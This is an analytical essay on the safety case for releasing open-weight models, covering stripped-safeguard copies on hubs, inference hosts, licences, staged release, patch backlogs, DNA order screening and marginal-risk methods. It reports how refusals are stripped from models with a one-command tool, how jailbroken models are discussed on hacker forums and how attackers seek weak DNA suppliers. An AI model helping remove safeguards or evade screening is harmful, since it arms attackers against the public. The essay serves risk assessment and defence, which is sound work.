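Removal achieves so little mainly because of the copies. Other users repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, in formats that suit different machines and under accounts that the original maker does not control. Hugging Face removed one account that had published 936 compressed copies, but versions of those models remain available elsewhere. Making a new original has also become easier. It took some knowledge of how language models work until November 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced the job to one command, and monthly production rose from about 89 originals to about 338.

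Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and 10a Labs suggests that changes at a few such accounts would affect far more of the supply than action against the 1,055 or more people who strip safeguards from models. That may be true for a while, but the three accounts lead because they use convenient automated software, which others could also run. Their current share is therefore a poor guide to how much of the supply would permanently disappear without them.

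Hugging Face does not seem to apply its policy consistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM 5.3, stripped of its safeguards, that its maker advertised for offensive hacking. Another stripped version from the same account stayed up, as did models by other people that also advertised hacking, and the company did not explain the difference. Part of the difficulty is that the policy concerns what a model is designed for. Heretic's developer says that stripping a model just makes it answer questions. A hub that accepts this argument will remove models with incriminating names and keep identical ones with neutral names.

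Even when a hub bans models, users may move them elsewhere. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised to save the models and uploaded them to another site. Civitai's own figures would have counted these models as removed, so a developer has to count the copies that remain anywhere, including on the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee, which the 10a Labs survey did not cover.

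**Gated downloads.** A hub can also make people request access before they download a model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share a username and email address with the model's authors, who may request more information. Anyone can create an email address, so the standard form will not stop a careful attacker. Whoever uploaded the file also controls the gate. The stripped GLM 5.3 that stayed up is gated, so applicants send their details to the person who removed the safeguards. A gate is much stronger when the developer checks each applicant before anyone has a copy, but then the weights are not yet public.

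**Inference hosts.** Many people who use a large open-weight model never download it. They send requests to an inference host, a company that runs the model on its own chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Hosts also have some of the control that the developer has lost. They can run classifiers on requests, limit use, keep logs and ban customers, much as the developer of a hosted model does.

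Hosts have that control only over people who choose to use them, and some compete by offering fewer restrictions. Venice.ai commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model, with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and sells access to such models for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. Hosts usually charge more for the text a model writes, but even at five times that price, the 300 answers would cost 60 cents. If one company offers a stripped Kimi K3 on similar terms, anyone who can pay for an account will be able to use it without the 16 chips. The company would still have logs, which could help the police afterwards.

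Moderation is rare in other parts of the market too. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the hub would undress a woman on request. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which fights images of child abuse, as saying that offenders prefer open models because they can work offline on their own devices, where there is almost no opportunity to detect them.

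A developer could justify counting hosts' controls if nearly everyone capable of the harm had to use a host, and if tests showed that every host blocked harmful requests. The first condition might hold for novices using a very large model in the first months after its release. The survey by 10a Labs gives some idea of how scattered use is for smaller models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications built on stripped models and judged 25% of them openly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a program and library for running models locally, and those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Even if both cooperated fully, their controls would cover at most 57% of the applications through the routes named in the instructions.

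### Licences and provenance marks

Some developers forbid harmful uses in a licence or a separate use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for anything.

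Use policies, where they exist, are hard to enforce. Developers rarely learn of violations, and American courts are sceptical of terms that users could reach through a link but never had to accept. Licences also rest on copyright, which requires a human author and so may not cover weights at all. The popular Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that Chae and colleagues think it leaves no room for limits on use.

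The open model Apertus 1.5 addresses one of these problems. Its developers publish it under Apache 2.0, but people must accept a use policy before downloading it, and the site records that they did. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does not claim that this is legally sufficient. The record would help show that a user knew the terms, but it doesn't resolve the policy's conflict with the licence, and it covers only people who download the model from the site, not those who get a copy from them.

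After that, the restrictions soon disappear from view. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied 2,142,823 model pages on Hugging Face and traced which models people had made from which. They began with 1,916 models that carried restrictions on use and followed their descendants for up to ten steps, where a step might be a round of fine-tuning, a merger with another model or compression. The share of descendants that still visibly carried a restriction after *h* steps was approximately

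2^(−h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. By the seventh step, Xu and colleagues could determine from public information, for only 9% of the models, whether restrictions applied.

This happens mostly because people leave the licence field empty, though some change it. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found 119,898 models, about 13.2% of those it analysed, published without restrictive terms that should have been kept. Some descendants of Llama 3, for instance, carried an Apache 2.0 label. Neither study measured how people used the models, and a missing label does not prove misuse. A person planning an attack would ignore the label anyway, but labels affect whether a law-abiding company, or a hub that wants to enforce the terms, can find out what the terms are.

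Xu and colleagues also simulated repairs. Automatically copying each parent model's licence to its descendants didn't make much difference unless the hub applied the rule almost everywhere, because many family trees begin with a model that has no stated licence. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked with moderate enforcement. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises owners who need compliance to add contracts or gated access.

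Provenance methods try to identify a model from its file rather than its label. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights before publication, or others can compare two models and infer that one descends from the other. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) develops such a comparison to fill in missing information about a model's origins. A hub could use this kind of comparison to recognise a model that has been stripped of its safeguards and uploaded under a neutral name. Checking for exact copies of the file would not be enough, because compressing a model changes its weights.

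These methods help only where someone can inspect the model, which excludes private copies on an attacker's computer. An attacker who knows about a watermark may also be able to train it away. Knowing that a model descends from Kimi K3 doesn't establish who removed its safeguards or what they used it for. A developer who wants to rely on a mark for hub moderation should test whether it survives the usual compression formats, heavy fine-tuning and merging with other models, and how often the check wrongly flags unrelated models. The hub must also agree to scan uploads for the mark.

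### Restricting the most hazardous data

Access to data matters most for models whose safety depends on filtering their training data, because an attacker needs suitable text or measurements to restore the missing knowledge.

The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to human genetic data, though its aim is to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples. Researchers can use the data only after they describe their project, their institution signs an agreement and a committee approves the request. In 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed grading data about pathogens by hazard, as laboratories are already graded by safety level. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover a narrow class, such as measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Such a proposal binds nobody until a funder, journal or government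 adopts it, so a developer can rely only on the rules that a dataset's holder actually applies.

Restrictions work much better on data that nobody has published yet. Viral protein sequences have been in public databases for years, and closing those databases now would not recover the copies that laboratories already hold. By contrast, a team that makes new laboratory measurements can put them under controlled access from the start. An attacker would then have to deceive the committee that approves access, steal the data or repeat the experiments. Theft is a serious possibility, given that AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

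A developer that successfully filters hazardous documents out of its training data is left with a collection that is close to a ready-made set for retraining the model. The developer can delete this collection or keep it as securely as unreleased weights. However, if it names the public collections it started from and publishes the filtered result, anyone can recover the removed documents by comparing the two. Scientists value that openness, so a developer may have to choose between publishing all its training data and claiming that the removed material is hard to find.

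Attackers could also get the knowledge from any capable model without the same filter, by having it write explanations and worked problems and then training the filtered model on them. Restricting the original papers would not prevent this, although attackers might do better to use the unfiltered model directly.

A developer can measure the value of restricting data by having two teams fine-tune separate copies of the model. One team uses the best training data it can find without special permission, and the other also has access to the restricted data. The developer then compares each copy's score with a danger threshold, such as 60 points.

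- If the first team reaches 62, the restriction makes no difference, because open data is already enough.
- If the first team reaches 45 and the second 66, the safety of the release depends on the restriction.
- If the second team reaches only 52, the developer can leave the restriction out of the argument, provided that eight points are a sufficient margin.

In the second case, the developer needs the data's owner to keep the restriction in place for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. Violations would also be hard to notice. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

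### Counting a control that somebody else can drop

The risk estimate for a release should count controls that the developer does not run, if they work, because the actual risk depends on what stands in an attacker's way, whoever put it there. Counting only the developer's own controls would be simpler but would make the estimate less accurate. It would also exclude DNA synthesis screening, and the safety case for hosted models already includes reports to the police.

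Published weights outlast many policies, and the developer cannot withdraw them when an outside control fails. American chip policy has changed quickly. The January 2025 rule lasted about four months before BIS said it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two weeks after the rule took effect, still treats both a deal with China and strict enforcement as possible. Pressure on hosts is just as unsettled. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that the Treasury Secretary considered sanctions "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions on open models.

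A developer can put the effect of a control, and of losing it, into figures. Let R₀ be the yearly risk without the control, *k* the share of serious attempts that have to pass through it, and *b* the share of those that it stops for good. The risk with the control is

R₁ = R₀ × (1 − k × b)

An attempt that moves to another provider or hub does not count towards *b*. If the control covers 80% of attempts and stops 75% of those, 40% of the risk remains. Now let T be the most risk the developer may accept in a year. If R₁ is below T but R₀ is above it, the longest the control can be absent in any one year is

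(T − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

as a fraction of that year. With R₀ = 10, R₁ = 4 and T = 6, the answer is one third, or four months. The developer can rely on the control only if it has good reason to think that someone would restore or replace it within that time. If R₀ is itself below T, the control provides extra safety and its loss is not critical.

This suggests three conditions for counting an outside control in the argument. The developer should name the organisation that operates the control, and preferably have that organisation's written commitment to give notice of changes. The developer should also have measured the control's coverage, using tests that let attackers look for the weakest provider. Finally, it should state in advance which events will trigger a review of the argument.

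| Control | Operator | What to measure | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Each cloud company | How often testers with false identities get enough chips from any provider | A large provider drops its checks, or a version of the model with the same dangerous skill runs on one cheap machine |
| Hub moderation | Hugging Face, Ollama and other hubs | Downloads of a stripped copy before removal, and copies left anywhere a month later | A hub changes its owner or policy |
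| Screening by inference hosts | Each host | Share of harmful test requests that at least one host answers | Any host offers a stripped version |
| Licence terms | The developer, through the courts | Violations found and stopped | A court refuses to enforce the terms |
| Restricted datasets | The owner of each dataset | Model scores after training with and without the restricted data | A leak, or publication of equivalent data |

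Some of these events have already happened. Stokel-Walker reports Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which alone would be a reason for a developer that relies on the hub's moderation to ask whether the new owner will continue it.

A review after publication can still lead the developer to postpone its next release, warn the operators of other controls or help pay for a replacement control. The developer should therefore arrange those responses before it publishes, while it can still decide not to publish. On present evidence, none of the controls in the table has enough measured coverage to show on its own that safeguards are sufficient. The cost of computing comes closest, for novices and the very largest models, but it stops being a barrier for them once a host offers a copy with the safeguards removed.

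## Staged release and defences against the harm itself

An attacker with an unrestricted model and enough chips to run it can still fail. The target may already have fixed the flaw that the attack needs, or a company that makes DNA may refuse the attacker's order. A developer can therefore argue that society can withstand a dangerous capability if defences are in place before the weights are published. The usual way to give defenders time is staged release, which means giving selected users access first and publishing the weights later, if at all. Whether this gives them enough time depends on how fast they work, and figures on their speed are now available for cybersecurity.

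### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusals, data filtering and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three and aims to reduce the expected harm from a capability that has already spread.

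One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can *avoid* some attempts by making its employees' names and addresses hard to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff and flagging suspicious messages, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can *remedy* a successful attack by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand, which makes the stolen files less useful. The table applies the same division to two larger harms. The power grid entries come from Bernardi and colleagues' discussion of cyberterrorism, and the pathogen entries extend it.

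| | Attack on a power grid | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defending | Patching flaws, sharing warnings | Early detection, masks, cleaner indoor air |
| Remedying | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Treatments and vaccines |

Avoidance, defence and remedies change different numbers in the risk estimate. A hospital's backup generator, for example, lowers the damage from an attack but is no evidence about how many attacks succeed. If avoidance removes 20% of attempts, defence stops half of the rest and remedies halve the damage, then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of the original risk remains. This assumes that each layer works as well on the attempts that got past the previous one as it would on all attempts. If the same skilled people get past every layer, the 20%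 estimate is too low.

Bernardi and colleagues also warn that adaptation may come too late. Societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood its effects, and AI could create problems faster than institutions respond to them. They therefore recommend staged release, which they class as a control on how a capability spreads rather than as adaptation. Its value depends on what other people do with the extra time.

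### Who gets access, and when to stop

Thinking Machines describes a series of stages between a private model and a public one, but does not specify what should stop a release from advancing. The last column of this table suggests a stopping condition for each stage.

| Stage | Who gets access | What they can find out | What should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted hosted access | Trusted defenders, such as makers of widely used software | Which weaknesses the model finds, and how long repairs take | Serious flaws still have no fix |
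| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders with their own data | Whether an adapted model catches more attacks, and what else fine-tuning brings out | Fine-tuning uses up the safety margin |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | How easily the safeguards come off | Researchers recover a skill that the developer had reported as missing |
| Monitored public access | Anyone with an account | What people try to misuse the model for | A new kind of misuse appears that nobody can yet defend against |
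| Open weights | Everyone | Whatever outsiders choose to report | Nothing, since no later stage exists |

At every stage before the last, the developer can close accounts and return to an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues list a further option, letting approved users download the weights. That can soon amount to publication. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model, restricted in the same way, leaked after only a week. The irreversible step is therefore the first one in which a copy leaves the developer's machines. Vetted researchers can do most of their work on those machines without downloading the weights.

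Misuse during the monitored stages is a good reason to stop, but its absence is only weak evidence that the weights would be safe. People who misuse a hosted model know that the developer may be watching, and a patient attacker will wait until the weights can be downloaded. These stages give the developer more reliable evidence of how quickly defenders act on what they find.

It is better to publish the weights once a stated condition is met, such as a fix for every serious flaw that the partners found, than on a fixed date. A developer that promises to publish in six months will leave defenders exposed if they need nine, and will delay release by four months without helping them if they need only two. Özcan and colleagues similarly want openness in general to depend on demonstrated safety and not on commercial pressure. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 for Z.AI before the company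 published the weights.

A delay also works only while attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the second month of a six-month delay, the last four months provide no protection against that capability.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks after that contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft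 Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models for the number of discoveries. Large companies with paid security teams can evidently use early access to fix flaws.

Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, have not kept up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. A message on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026) records the May figures.

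| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days the maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some reports are wrong, so the true backlog is smaller. But Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

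The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws, far fewer than Anthropic's 629 and only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added 11,813 candidates in the meantime. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the numbers differ because VulnCheck counted entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and promotes its products in the same post. For judging a delay, 629 is the better figure, because a released patch protects people even if the ledger doesn't mark the flaw as fixed. It is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

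More discovery would not solve this, because the shortage is of people who can check the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public when VulnCheck counted them, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. KIberblick runs a far smaller search and checks every finding before it tells a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix.

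AI can also write patches, but it has been less reliable at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Stronger models have come out since, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, but a developer who expects AI to clear the backlog should first test whether it can.

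After a maintainer releases a patch, users still have to install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) summarises a report by the rating agency Moody's, which gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. Attackers move much faster. For 43 serious flaws that attackers began to use in the third quarter of 2026, the average time from public announcement to first use was three days, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

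These figures allow a rough comparison with the length of a delay. Let *f* be the share of known flaws that have a patch when the delay begins, *L* the length of the delay in days, and *m* the median time to install a patch. If people install patches at a steady rate, the share of exposure that remains when the weights come out is

1 − f × (1 − 2^(−L/m))

The 107-day median is the right one for *m*, since before the release attackers are not yet using these flaws.

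| Delay | 12% of flaws have a patch | 50% have a patch | All have a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 95% | 78% | 56% |
| 180 days | 92% | 66% | 31% |
| 365 days | 89% | 55% | 9% |

The exact percentages mean little because the calculation treats all flaws alike, leaves out patches that appear during the delay, and combines data on open-source projects with a survey of organisations in general. The overall pattern, that waiting a year instead of three months hardly helps when few flaws have a patch, is more reliable. In that case, money spent on checking reports and writing fixes would protect more people than a longer delay.

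One objection is that attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck found that they had used only two of the 442 published flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. Krebs cites a count of 26 Microsoft flaws in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities so far in 2026, when the company had patched more than 4,000. Defenders can therefore achieve a lot by repairing the right few dozen first. But those counts come from a period when writing an attack took scarce skill. Attackers can learn from each patch where the mistake was, and GLM 5.3 has already exploited Firefox fixes this way at little cost. If attacks become that cheap for many programs, the share of flaws that attackers use could rise quickly, and past exploitation would be a poor guide to future exploitation.

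### Do open weights help defenders more?

Some advocates of open models object to the delay because it keeps a useful tool from defenders. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who have the weights can adapt a model to their own systems, respond to an attack without sending confidential records to another company, and avoid depending on a few providers. For example, Thinking Machines points out that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. OpenAI turned its own gpt-oss into models that screen text for safety violations. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the standard of the leading closed models.

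This is good evidence that defenders use open models, but it does not establish that they gain more than attackers do. The same Axios article describes Russian-language forums where hackers discuss how easily GLM-5.2 can be jailbroken. An attacker also needs only one flaw that somebody has left unpatched, while a defender needs a maintainer to accept the report, write a sound patch and release it, and then needs thousands of users to install it. A free model speeds up only some of the defender's work.

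How much open weights help defenders depends on what they could do without them. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says that this service keeps most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor users and revoke access. That is reasonable for a security firm that can pass vetting, but less so for a hospital that cannot send patient data off its own systems, or for a two-person software project too little known to be offered access. Open weights add the most for these defenders, who are also among the slowest to patch.

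The best evidence for optimism is that attackers have so far made limited use of AI. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and one of its executives said that the surge in discovery had not led to a surge in exploitation. This evidence covers the third quarter of 2026, when the most capable hacking models were closed, so it is weaker support for claims about what will happen once equally capable models are public. Bernardi and colleagues would use the lag before public models catch up to give defenders the leading models first. The UK AI Security Institute puts that lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, little more than one or two median patching times.

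### Screening DNA orders

Early access to a model lets defenders repair software but not human bodies, so in biology the argument relies more on denying attackers materials. Tse and colleagues give the screening of DNA orders as an example. Specialist companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer is a real organisation with a plausible need. If there is a match, an expert reviews the order and may refuse it or ask the customer for an explanation.

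Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, follow a common protocol and, by the group's estimate, hold about 80% of world capacity. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. British guidance from October 2024 is not binding. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. None of these measures alone requires a private American buyer to use a company that screens, and a developer has to check which rules are in force on the day of release.

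The share of capacity covered by screening is also the wrong measure, since an attacker needs only one willing supplier, as with rented chips. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the material. A single test cannot settle how well screening works today, but this result is strong evidence against developers who treat the existence of screening as proof that it works.

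Even perfect screening of DNA orders would leave gaps. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves, and AI tools can design sequences that resemble nothing in the database. Screening also doesn't prevent harms that need no synthetic DNA, such as chemical weapons or a pathogen that someone takes from nature.

Staged release can help with the second of these gaps. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and several screening companies used AI design tools to produce variants of dangerous proteins, found that the screening software missed many of them, and updated it before publishing their findings. The updated software still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. A developer could give screening companies the same kind of head start with a new model, and delay releasing the weights until the companies have fixed the weaknesses it reveals.

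### Stating a defence as a premise

A risk estimate needs premises that specify the harm, the share of attempts that a defence will stop, and the date by which it will do so. The fact that DNA companies screen their orders specifies none of these. One usable premise would be that by 1 March, screening will stop at least 60% of attempts to obtain a listed virus by people who have the model with its safeguards removed. Someone could test this premise and find it false.

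The share of attackers that screening stops has to be calculated across a mixture of attackers. Suppose that 70% order from the first company they find and screening stops 90% of them, while the other 30% look for a weak supplier and screening stops 10% of them. Screening then stops 66% overall. If the model gives good advice on choosing suppliers, so that only 40% still order from the first company, the share falls to 42%, although no company has changed its checks. Testers should therefore have the modified model's help when they measure the defence. Otherwise, they will measure how well it worked before the release.

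The share that the developer needs follows from the risk limit. If R₀ is the yearly risk without the defence and T the limit, the defence must stop at least

s = 1 − T/R₀

of the risk. With R₀ = 20 and T = 5, it has to stop 75%. Suppose that defenders have reached 40% when the weights come out and improve steadily to 75% over the next six months. The risk in the first year is then 4.25 in the first half and 2.5 in the second, or 6.75 in total, which is over the limit. If the developer had waited the six months, it would have been 5.

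That wait is possible only before the model is copied. Thousands of people can download a model on its first day, while a patch takes months to reach half of its users and a screening law can take years. A developer who waits for measured coverage can postpone the release if defences fall behind schedule, but has no remedy after publishing on a mistaken forecast that defenders will catch up. Measured coverage also has to exceed the required share, because attackers will keep improving the published model while defenders are still installing protection against its first version.

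## Measuring risk against what is already available

Even if defences stop too few attacks and a capable team can strip out the safeguards, a developer may still have an argument for publishing the weights. If attackers can already download a model that helps them just as much, releasing another adds little harm. To estimate this added harm, called marginal risk, the developer has to work out what attackers would use if the weights stayed private.

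### Harm with the release and without it

Let H be the harm from one kind of misuse over a stated period. The marginal risk of a release is

ΔR = E[H | release] − E[H | no release]

where E stands for the expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. Anything that would happen either way belongs in both terms, including rivals' later releases and improvements in defences.

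With *a* attempts in the period, a chance *p* that each succeeds and average damage *D* from a success, the formula becomes

ΔR = a₁p₁D₁ − a₀p₀D₀

where 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it. Suppose that without the release 100 people would attempt an attack in a year and 2% would succeed. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, the release adds one successful attack. But it may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rise to 150, successes go from 2 to 4.5, and the release adds 2.5. An experiment that measures only how much the model helps each participant would miss more than half of that.

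The period over which harm is counted matters because the difference between releasing a model and withholding it may shrink over time. If a model would add 6 units of harm a year, but a rival will publish an equally useful one in four months anyway, the release adds about 2 units in total.

### Six steps, applied to the search for software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time, because a broad label such as "cybersecurity risk" covers threats that have little in common. One of the paper's worked examples is automated search for security flaws.

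1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here, attackers ranging from lone hackers to state teams use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools before open models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program odd inputs until it crashes.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
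4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Closed models were easier to monitor, but a provider would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a security team's.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer and helped explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
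6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

On this basis Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in February 2024. By late 2026 two of the six answers need revising. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show that an open model can do this work cheaply, though researchers, not criminals, ran them. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws also casts doubt on the assumption that defenders will keep up. Because the assumptions are written down, later readers can see which ones no longer hold, and a developer can't simply reuse the old conclusion.

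The same procedure led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and simple face-swapping programs had existed for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. Open image models still added considerable risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with others who had no technical skill. Defences were also weak, because many of the models run on a phone.

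Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, one study for each kind of misuse: spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the studies were incomplete. Their findings could still be correct, but by themselves they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

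Comparing models with what is already available also helps explain why people disagreed so much about these studies. One study of biological weapons found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Two others found that language models did not significantly improve access to such information compared with the internet. These findings are compatible because a model can give accurate information without adding much to what people can already find online.

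Kapoor and colleagues asked whether critics had shown that open models add risk, and mostly found that they had not. Developers who cite this scoring to argue that their safeguards are sufficient still have to show that their release adds little risk, which a shortage of evidence from critics doesn't establish. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but they acknowledged that the economic benefits of openness were largely undocumented too.

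The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. A developer who completes all six steps therefore has only one input to a release decision.

### How governments adopted the idea

In October 2023 a US executive order called for a report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was responsible for the report. Many organisations that responded to its request for comments urged it to focus on marginal risk. They included Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Mozilla, which had commercial or institutional reasons to favour openness, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Bommasani and others made the same case in a separate comment.

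The definition of marginal risk in NTIA's *Background* chapter is close to the one in Kapoor and colleagues' paper, which the chapter cites. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater for models with open weights than for closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it must come from future open models, beyond those that people can already download.

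These conditions set three baselines, and a risk has to exceed all of them, so the most demanding one decides the outcome. This makes it hard to show that any single release poses a large marginal risk. NTIA set the test this way because it was considering whether the government should restrict weights, and restricting one model achieves little if an equivalent is already in circulation. It also wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

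NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not require restrictions on them. Developers who rely on the report should include its warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The report also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after publication. Malicious fine-tuning before release reduces this problem because it lets a developer measure what the model would add to the risk from existing systems.

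The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, brought the idea to governments beyond the United States. It too considered how much risk open weights add to the risk from closed models and other existing technology. By then, "marginal risk" was a standard term in debates about open releases, but people could still use it for quite different comparisons.

### Five possible baselines

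Comparing a model with **web search and other ordinary tools** isolates what AI contributes. This baseline suited the first capable open models, but it no longer covers all of an attacker's options, since anyone who would use a new open model could use an older one. It is still useful for estimating the total risk from AI.

Existing open models are the natural comparison for the next open release. The developer has to give both the old and new models the same fine-tuning, tools and number of attempts. If the developer puts little effort into both, the comparison may miss a skill that only the new model has.

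**Closed models as sold.** Most people can use a leading closed model only with its refusals, classifiers and account checks in place. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work, and want analysts to examine how easily attackers get past them. NTIA similarly said in 2024 that the protections on closed models might add a lot of safety, but that little was known about how well they worked.

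**Closed models with safeguards off.** Testers often remove a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this when they compared American models with Kimi K3, and CAISI notes that the public versions have the safeguards switched on. The comparison shows which developer has the more capable model, but it shows what an attacker could otherwise use only if the attacker can also remove the safeguards.

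Withholding a model does little good if a competitor soon publishes a similar one. The strength of this argument depends on how well supported the forecast is. A developer deciding in July 2026 whether to release a model could cite Moonshot's announcement that it would publish Kimi K3's weights by the 27th. That is much stronger evidence than a general expectation that somebody will catch up.

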